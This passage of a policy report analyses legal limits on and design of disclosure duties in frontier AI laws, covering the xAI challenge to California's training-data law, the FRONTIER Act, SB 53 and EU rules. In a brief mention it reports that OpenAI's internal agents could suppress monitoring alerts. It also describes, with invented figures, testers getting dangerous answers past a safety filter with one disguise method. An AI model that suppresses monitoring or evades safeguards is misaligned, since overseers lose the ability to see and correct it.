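A law that requires a company to publish a report compels speech, so the First Amendment limits it. Courts review such laws with varying strictness. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Commercial speech gets less protection. Laws that regulate it usually face intermediate scrutiny, under which they must directly advance a substantial interest without demanding more than necessary.

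The most lenient test for compelled commercial disclosures comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to say so. Under this test, a government can make a company disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own service if the requirement is reasonably related to the government's purpose and not unduly burdensome.

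Later cases have narrowed that rule. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a California law that made pregnancy clinics post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion, because the notice concerned other providers' services and a controversial subject. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California probably could not make online businesses write assessments of how far their products exposed children to harmful material. Businesses would have had to give those assessments to the state on request, so a duty to report to the government can still raise First Amendment problems.

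*NetChoice* is an uncomfortable precedent for frontier AI laws, because they too make companies write about risk. But an AI evaluation can mostly avoid opinions on lawful speech and report facts, such as a model breaking into a test network in three of ten attempts. The FRONTIER Act's standard, whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, calls for a contested opinion, and a duty to publish the developer's own answer would be much easier to challenge in court.

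The Oregon drug case helps legislators here. The Ninth Circuit treated the price reports as commercial speech, even though companies had to explain internal decisions in them, and held that the law survived intermediate scrutiny. The judges counted the state's publication of the information in the law's favour, because courts have repeatedly found this less intrusive than making a company deliver the message itself. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, partoftheappeal concludes that reporting duties in that circuit now face strict scrutiny only if they require a political or ideological statement.

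Judge Carlos Bea, dissenting on this point, thought the state could probably demand plain facts such as past prices and sales revenue, but not an account of why a company had raised its prices. If the Supreme Court adopted his view, a duty to disclose test scores would probably survive a legal challenge, but a duty to explain a developer's safety decisions would be at risk.

### The challenge to California's training-data law

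xAI's pending challenge to California's AB 2013 applies several of these rules to AI. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. It lists twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. In a commentary for LawAI, Bahrad Sokhansanj finds the law modest on its face (Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

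Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general over the state's training data law on 29 December 2025. It claimed that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels speech and is unconstitutionally vague. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". A day after suing, it published a short summary that it said revealed no trade secrets.

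On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) gives a detailed account of his order:

- **Right to sue.** xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement, because it had complied only partly and the state had not ruled out acting against it.
- **Property.** Datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had described the industry in general terms. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive.
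- **Speech.** Because AB 2013 makes companies address the public directly, it would normally face strict scrutiny. The judge thought it probably regulated commercial speech, since it helps people compare products, and applied intermediate scrutiny instead.
- **Vagueness.** The record was too thin for a ruling in xAI's favour, and xAI had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" freely in its own complaint.

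The property ruling allows xAI to return with specific facts, which it could ask to file under seal so that proving the secret does not disclose it. However, xAI's voluntary summary may weaken its claim, because if the state accepts a summary of that kind as enough, the law has taken no property from xAI.

xAI may have a stronger argument about timing. PPC Land reports that the law covers models released since 2022, even those no longer in regular use. The reasoning in *Monsanto* depends on a company being free to keep its secret and stay out of the market. A developer that released and withdrew a model before the law existed no longer has that choice, so its claim would be stronger than that of a developer releasing a model today.

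xAI's free speech claim came closest to succeeding. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on it, as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but he could suspend the law only if a win was likely. He found the record undeveloped on whether AB 2013 requires more disclosure than necessary.

xAI appealed. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical of its case and brought up their own recent rulings on drug prices and climate disclosure, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, as noted by Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* Judges' questions are an unreliable guide to their votes, and the appeal concerns only the refusal to suspend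 the law.

A broad ruling on speech would matter far beyond training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that strict scrutiny could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, and that even intermediate scrutiny gives companies a stronger basis for suing. California and several supporters, including the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, want the most lenient test. In its brief, the institute argues for substantial leeway for laws that produce accurate and useful information about commercial products (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*). xAI has also taken its argument to the Supreme Court, where the docket lists its brief in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026), the Oregon case under its new name.

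Even if California wins, the ruling may not protect every duty in a frontier AI law. Judge Bernal's reasoning relied on AB 2013 helping people choose a product, so it does not easily extend to a public report on a model that a company uses only internally and nobody can buy. Legislators who want information on internal use therefore have a legal reason to ask for it in a report to the government rather than in a public one.

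### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they receive confidential. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as public and national security. They may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers, and they must secure it against intrusion and delete it once they no longer need it.

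Developers therefore cannot refuse a lawful request merely because the answer contains a trade secret. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template. California's AB 2013 requires a similar summary but leaves "high-level" undefined, while the Act's template specifies how much detail is enough.

Article 78 also differs from FOIA in how requests for the file are handled. Under the EU's regulation on access to documents, the Commission must release a document despite harm to commercial interests if an overriding public interest requires it. FOIA's Exemption 4 has no general test that weighs secrecy against the public interest. European developers' files are thus somewhat more exposed in principle, although the Commission makes the initial decision on whether an overriding interest exists.

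### Writing the duty

An American statute should state, before developers file anything, which parts of their filings the government may publish and on what grounds. This follows from *Monsanto* and applies to voluntary programmes as well. If an agency attracts participants by promising secrecy, the government cannot safely rely on a later law to publish what they submitted. Making disclosure a condition of permission to release a model would further strengthen the government's position, but a legislature should not require a licence for that reason alone.

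The law should make disclosure to the government and disclosure to the public separate duties in separate sections. The government can then receive exact compute figures, private test questions and the details of safeguards, while the public gets findings and ranges. If the agency publishes those findings itself, the law is also easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than one that makes each developer publish its own account, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do.

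The public disclosure duty should put facts and explanations in separate subsections. The Ninth Circuit noted that courts should normally strike down only the unconstitutional part of a statute. If the requirement to publish test results is separate from the requirement to publish the developer's opinion of them, a court can easily strike down the second and leave the first in force.

The statute also needs a check on secrecy claims. Under Oregon's law, drug makers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports by May 2020, and PhRMA put the total above 10,500 by December 2023. The state had not published any of the information they covered. Some of those claims were surely justified, but an agency with a small staff cannot examine thousands. An AI law could make a claim lapse unless the developer explains by a deadline, for each item, what a competitor could do with it. Information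 that is dangerous to publish should always stay confidential, even if the developer misses the deadline, because releasing it would put the public at risk.

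## Who sees what: the public, the government and independent evaluators

Under layered disclosure, the public gets a report, the government gets a fuller file, and an independent evaluator gets whatever access it needs to check both. A person deciding whether to trust a model rarely needs to know how its filter works, but someone checking the developer's claims about the filter does. The public report can safely leave out details if someone with the full record can confirm that what remains is true.

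The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would create all three layers of access, for the public, the government and independent evaluators. Under its clauses, however, some information could fail to pass from one layer to another.

### The public model report

The bill lists eleven items for the report that a developer publishes on each new or substantially modified model. Seven describe the product, such as its release date, the languages it supports and a way to contact the company. The other four concern risk: the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk under its safety framework, the results of those assessments, how outsiders were involved, and any other steps the developer took under the framework.

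The bill does not define "results". Suppose a framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model scores above 50 percent on a test of laboratory knowledge, and a new model scores 48 percent with a margin of error of four points. The developer could publish those numbers, and readers would see that the case was too close to call, or it could publish only "below our threshold". The second version contains no redaction, so the developer would not have to justify anything, and the government would know no more than the public.

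The main weakness of the bill's rules on model reports is that they do not require a separate, fuller report for the government. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security therefore learns more than the public only if the developer includes information in the report and then redacts it from the public version. But the bill lets the Under Secretary prescribe formats, so a regulation could make developers report the score, the threshold, the margin of error and the version of the model tested in the machine-readable form the bill already requires.

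A developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement in a model report or convey a false impression, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. A statement that a model is "below our threshold" might be allowed, since it is literally true. The ban applies only to model reports, not to safety frameworks or audit summaries.

The exception for confidential deployments could keep a report from the public indefinitely. The developer decides whether security justifies the secrecy, and the postponement has no time limit. For example, a model supplied only to defence contractors might never get a public report. The Under Secretary would have the report from the start and could review the reason for secrecy once a year, but the bill does not require such a review.

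### Redactions

Before publishing, a developer may remove passages to protect a trade secret, its cybersecurity, its "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe and justify the redaction in the published version, keep the removed information for at least five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

California's SB 53 has similar rules. According to JD Supra's compliance guide, *California SB 53*, developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe each redaction and keep the original for five years. However, they do not have to send the original to the state.

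The federal bill's extra ground for redaction, risk-prevention mechanisms, is very broad. It covers filters, monitoring and the training that makes a model refuse requests, which is much of what a reader needs to judge whether a danger is under control. The clause arguably lets a developer remove not only details of how a filter recognises dangerous questions, but also test results, such as the filter failing in one test out of fifty, which would be far less useful to an attacker trying to get around it.

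The bill has a better rule for reports by the licensed assessors of very large developers. It allows redactions "only to the extent reasonably necessary" to protect the listed interests. Adding those words to the clause on model reports would let the developer hide the filter's design but not its failure rate.

Five years may also be too short. If a developer publishes a model's weights in 2027, people may still be using them in 2033, after the developer has deleted the redacted information. This matters more in California, where the developer may have the only copy. For yearly audit reports, the federal bill requires developers to keep the full text for as long as they have a frontier model deployed and for five years afterward. The same period would suit redacted model reports.

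### What evaluators and officials may read

Every large developer would hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it follows its own framework. The auditor would have access to all records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work, including the unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer could forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises.

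Such precautions make sense for model weights or a list of successful attacks. But an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to write the detailed assessment of internal controls that the bill requires. The clause also does not require the restrictions to be reasonable.

The clause on licensed assessors lets developers restrict access, but the restrictions must be narrowly tailored, and an assessor must report any material limit on its access. The restrictions may protect only trade secrets and confidential business information. Read literally, the clause would not let a developer stop an assessor from copying a working protocol for a pathogen if the protocol had no commercial value. The audit clause does mention public safety and national security, so combining the two would fix both clauses.

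Assessors would have to keep their full reports and supporting materials for at least five years. A firm that worked for three laboratories would hold a record of the weaknesses of all three, making it an attractive target for spies. The Under Secretary's regulations must provide for the secure handling of sensitive information, and they should cover the assessors' own computers.

The bill seems inconsistent about what officials may read. When a developer redacts a publication, the Under Secretary receives the unredacted text. But the developer sends only a redacted version of the yearly audit report to the Under Secretary, the Attorney General and participating state attorneys general, and the first two get the same version if they request the report. Giving officials less access to the audit report is backwards, because a developer has more reason to hide an auditor's criticism than its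 own account.

The gap may be narrower than it looks. The redaction clause applies to any "report or other information" that a developer publishes under that section of the bill, including the audit report. The duty to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy therefore arguably covers the audit report too. A developer would reply that the specific sentences on audit reports override the general clause, since courts often hold that specific provisions override general ones. The Under Secretary would see the whole report only on the first reading, and the Attorney General would not see it on either.

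Licensed assessors' reports do not have this problem. The assessor sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and the Under Secretary and the Attorney General can ask for the unredacted text and the supporting materials. The inconsistency therefore matters most for developers that are large but not very large, because an audit is the only regular outside check on them. Giving both federal officials the unredacted audit report would resolve the inconsistency.

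The government's copies also need protection from public-records requests. The bill exempts assessors' reports and supporting materials from disclosure under "section 552 of title 5", the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). But as the previous chapter explained, a new statute can rely on FOIA's Exemption 3 only if it specifically cites that exemption, which is paragraph (b)(3) of section 552. A court might uphold the bill's exemption anyway because its purpose is plain, but adding "(b)(3)" to the citation would remove the doubt.

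The exemption does not cover incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks or unredacted model reports, so the Under Secretary would have to rely on FOIA's general exemptions to withhold them. It also applies only under federal law, so copies held by state attorneys general who opt in would be subject to their states' public-records laws.

### The same information under other laws

The table shows who receives what under the three state laws, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and the proposed American AI Security Act.

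| Information | Public | Government | Independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | California, New York and Illinois: published. EU code: a summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk | EU code: full text | Illinois: yearly auditor, from 2028 |
| Report on a new model | California, New York and Illinois: published. EU code: a summary, on the same condition | EU code: full report. American AI Security Act: information on training, safety tests and deployment plans | EU code: outside testers contribute, with exceptions |
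| Serious incidents | California: anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | California: within 15 days. New York and Illinois: within 72 hours. EU code: within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No specific duty to inform them |
| Risks from internal use | California: confidential | California: summary every three months by default | No specific duty to inform them |
| Redacted passages | California: a description of what is missing | California: the developer keeps the original. EU code: full text, with an exception for national security law | Illinois: whatever the audit requires |
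| The model before release | No access | American AI Security Act: access for the National Security Agency (NSA) | EU code: access for outside testers |

The Future of Privacy Forum is the source for the American states' incident-reporting deadlines. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

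Under the EU code, officials receive the full documents, but the public may get only a summary. In California, the public can read the main documents, but the state receives little else about a model until something goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act would combine a public report, as in the American state laws, with an unredacted copy for the government. This is better than either approach, provided the report contains enough information.

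The American AI Security Act would send everything to the NSA. The voluntary federal reviews already work much like this. CBS News reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results or even confirm that a company took part. The public knew that the government was reviewing GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it.

### A biological-risk evaluation in three versions

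The following figures are invented. A developer gives its new model 200 questions about failed virology experiments and asks it to find the mistakes. With its refusals switched off, the model answers 62 percent correctly, while trained virologists average 40 percent. The developer's framework requires stronger safeguards above 50 percent, so the developer adds a filter. Testers then try 2,000 times to get dangerous answers past the filter and succeed 14 times.

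All 14 successes came from the 20 attempts that used one method of disguising the question. The filter's overall failure rate is 0.7 percent (14 of 2,000 attempts), but its failure rate against that method is 70 percent (14 of 20). The developer repairs the filter and repeats the tests before release.

| Part of the evaluation | Public report | Government file | Evaluator's access |
|---|---|---|---|
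| Dangerous ability | Overall score, virologists' average and threshold | Scores for each topic and how testers obtained them | Questions, answers and the model without refusals |
| Strength of the filter | Overall failure rate, the fact that one method usually worked, and the result after the repair | Description of the method and the full results | Complete logs and the chance to try new variations |
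| Design of the filter | A note that the developer has withheld it, with the reason | Full description | Full description and the working filter |
| Conclusion | The developer's judgement and the name of any outside tester | The evidence behind the judgement | Freedom to reach a different conclusion |

The public can learn from the overall score that the model has a dangerous ability. An attacker could learn from the scores for each topic which steps the model could help with most, so those scores belong in the government file. The trial of novices described earlier also suggests that the public report should state what the test did not measure, since good answers do not make someone competent in a laboratory.

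Now that the developer has repaired the filter, the public can learn that one method used to work. Before the repair, even that fact could have encouraged people to look for the method. If the developer planned to publish the weights, the 62 percent figure would be the relevant one for the public, since users could remove the filter.

A developer that published only the 0.7 percent figure would badly mislead its readers, even though the figure is true. The FRONTIER Act forbids knowingly conveying a false impression, but a reader of the public report could not detect this one. An evaluator with the logs could detect it in an afternoon, which is the best argument for giving evaluators the raw records rather than just a longer version of the developer's report.

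### The case for publication and the case for secrecy

Supporters of publication argue that the public knows too little about advanced AI models. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that neither lawmakers nor the public have "meaningful insight" into what unreleased and advanced models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted "public-facing transparency requirements to best advance accountability" (quoted in Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025).

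A published report lets outside researchers look for mistakes in the developer's tests. It also lets customers and legislators compare developers, but only if the developers measure similar things. They cannot compare one developer's score on a virology test with another's statement that its model is "below our threshold".

Publication also exposes the regulator to scrutiny. If an agency receives an alarming report and does nothing, keeping the report confidential protects the agency as well as the company. Outsiders cannot judge whether the federal review of GPT-6 Astra was thorough, for example, because they know neither the standard nor the result.

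The commercial case for secrecy is strongest for training methods. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* reports industry concerns that detailed disclosures about training data would let competitors reverse engineer a developer's training strategy. That is plausible for training data but much less so for safety test results, as the previous chapter explained.

A company that publishes a bad result may lose customers to one that never tested for the problem. This is a reason to require all frontier developers to test and publish their results, which would remove most of the advantage of not doing so.

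The danger from attackers justifies withholding methods and unrepaired flaws, as the biological example shows, but rarely the overall finding.

Publication may also make developers less candid. A company whose lawyers expect its reports to be used in lawsuits may write less, or ask its staff not to record doubts. Confidential reports to the government reduce this risk but don't remove it, because the government itself may sue.

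### What the first year of SB 53 shows

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but much of the evidence that would show how well it works is confidential. Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks are exempt from California's public-records law, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). The California Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, begins publishing anonymised yearly summaries in January 2027, so the public has no official count of incidents during the law's first year.

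The summaries may not add much. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an entry detailed enough to be useful to other developers could identify the company involved. The FRONTIER Act's yearly incident report to Congress, which must be anonymised and aggregated, would have the same problem.

SB 53 and the state measures modeled on it have prompted developers to document their practices. OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, and designed it to meet the requirements of all three states, according to Mondaq. However, SB 53 does not require developers to send the state unredacted copies of their documents, so no official routinely learns what they redacted.

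The year's most revealing disclosures were about the summer's break-ins, and SB 53 did not require companies to publish them. OpenAI released technical and independent reports on the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic described what it had found in its own evaluation records. Both companies kept releasing and selling models, so disclosing serious failures evidently did not ruin them. But they chose what to disclose and when, and Google took about four months to disclose its own case.

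The most detailed study of SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer. It describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own risk controls and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The report calls SB 53 a "critical first step", but says California should build up its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

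The study also lists the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices that California still has to make. If that is still unsettled after most of a year, developers have had a lot of freedom to decide how much to reveal. The study is more useful as a guide to running the law than as proof that the law has reduced risk. Its contributors have first-hand knowledge of the subject, and some have since joined organisations with a stake in it. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, one at Anthropic and one, an adviser, at OpenAI.

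Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is harsher, arguing that managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, while SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent". The analysis appeared ten days after the law took effect, so it assesses the law's text rather than its results. The summer's break-ins supported part of the criticism, because published promises did not prevent them.

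California's best-known enforcement action of the year concerns the Hugging Face attack. Around the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena asking further questions about cybersecurity incidents and risks (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). More than two months after the attack became public, the state still needed a subpoena to get the answers it wanted.

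Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, which rest on older and more general laws than SB 53. Those laws may suit the case better, because SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and its definition of a loss of control requires death or injury, which nobody has reported in the Hugging Face case. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

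The suit supports arguments both for and against publication. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's lack of transparency has hidden the full extent of its violations, and that its public promises about safety were deceptive. Because OpenAI published those promises, he could compare them with the facts. But he also cites OpenAI's report that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, so other companies may decide it is safer not to publish such findings. OpenAI replied that it had been open about the incident and that every major laboratory faces the same challenge. The court has not ruled on the claims.

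A legislature can reduce the penalty for candour by making disclosure compulsory, so that a company gains nothing by staying silent. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants the state to widen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. This would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened, but the government would learn what developers found only if they also had to report it.

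### Who checks an unjustified redaction

Suppose a developer removes the 70 percent failure rate from the biological report, citing a trade secret. Under SB 53, the developer would describe the redaction in the published report, but no state official would have the original for comparison. The Attorney General could investigate or sue if something made him suspicious enough.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have the original but no duty to compare it with the public version and no power to sue over the redaction. The US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could sue, but they would not automatically receive the original, so they might never learn of the problem. Requiring the Under Secretary to check redactions and refer improper ones to the attorneys general would address this.

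The bill has a procedure for disputed redactions in licensed assessors' reports. The Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can ask for a review, and the Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether the redaction is allowed. This is a good model, but it has two gaps. The bill sets no deadline for publishing the redacted passage after a decision against the developer, and researchers and journalists cannot ask for a review, although they are the readers most likely to notice that something is missing.

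Medicines regulators have much more experience with this problem. Since October 2016, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has published clinical reports from companies' applications to sell new medicines. A company proposes redactions and justifies each one, and the agency accepts or rejects them before publication. In the first year, the EMA accepted about a quarter of the redactions that companies proposed on commercial grounds. These commercial redactions appeared on roughly 0.01 percent of the 1.3 million pages it published.

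That record suggests that companies claim far more secrecy than they can justify when someone checks. The courts have supported the agency. In *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice let the agency release a clinical study report because PTC had not shown specifically how disclosing particular passages would harm it.

Full reports can also change what people believe about a product. Researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, spent years trying to get the complete trial reports on the influenza drug Tamiflu, which governments had stockpiled for a pandemic. Their 2014 review found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day and found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. The published articles had presented the drug more favourably.

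The US record on clinical trials shows that many sponsors miss a legal deadline to publish when nobody enforces it. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post summary results on a public website, generally within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that only 41 percent of the trials due had met the deadline, and that the government had not fined anyone.

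The comparison with medicines has limits. Patents and data protection periods keep copies of a drug off the market even after its trial data become public, while AI developers often rely on secrecy alone. A trial report rarely helps anyone attack the public, but parts of an AI evaluation might. The EMA reviews medicines before sale, so companies have a strong reason to cooperate. These differences justify more redactions in AI reports, but they do not justify letting the developer make the final decision on what to redact.

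Checking every redaction would not take a large staff either, because there are far fewer frontier models than clinical documents. On the median forecast discussed earlier, developers would release about 34 new models above 10^26 operations in 2028. At 200 pages per report, an invented figure, officials would have 6,800 pages to check, about half a percent of what the EMA published in the first year of its publication programme. Such work can still be among the first to suffer when an agency is short of people. The EMA suspended most of its programme in 2018 while it moved from London to Amsterdam.
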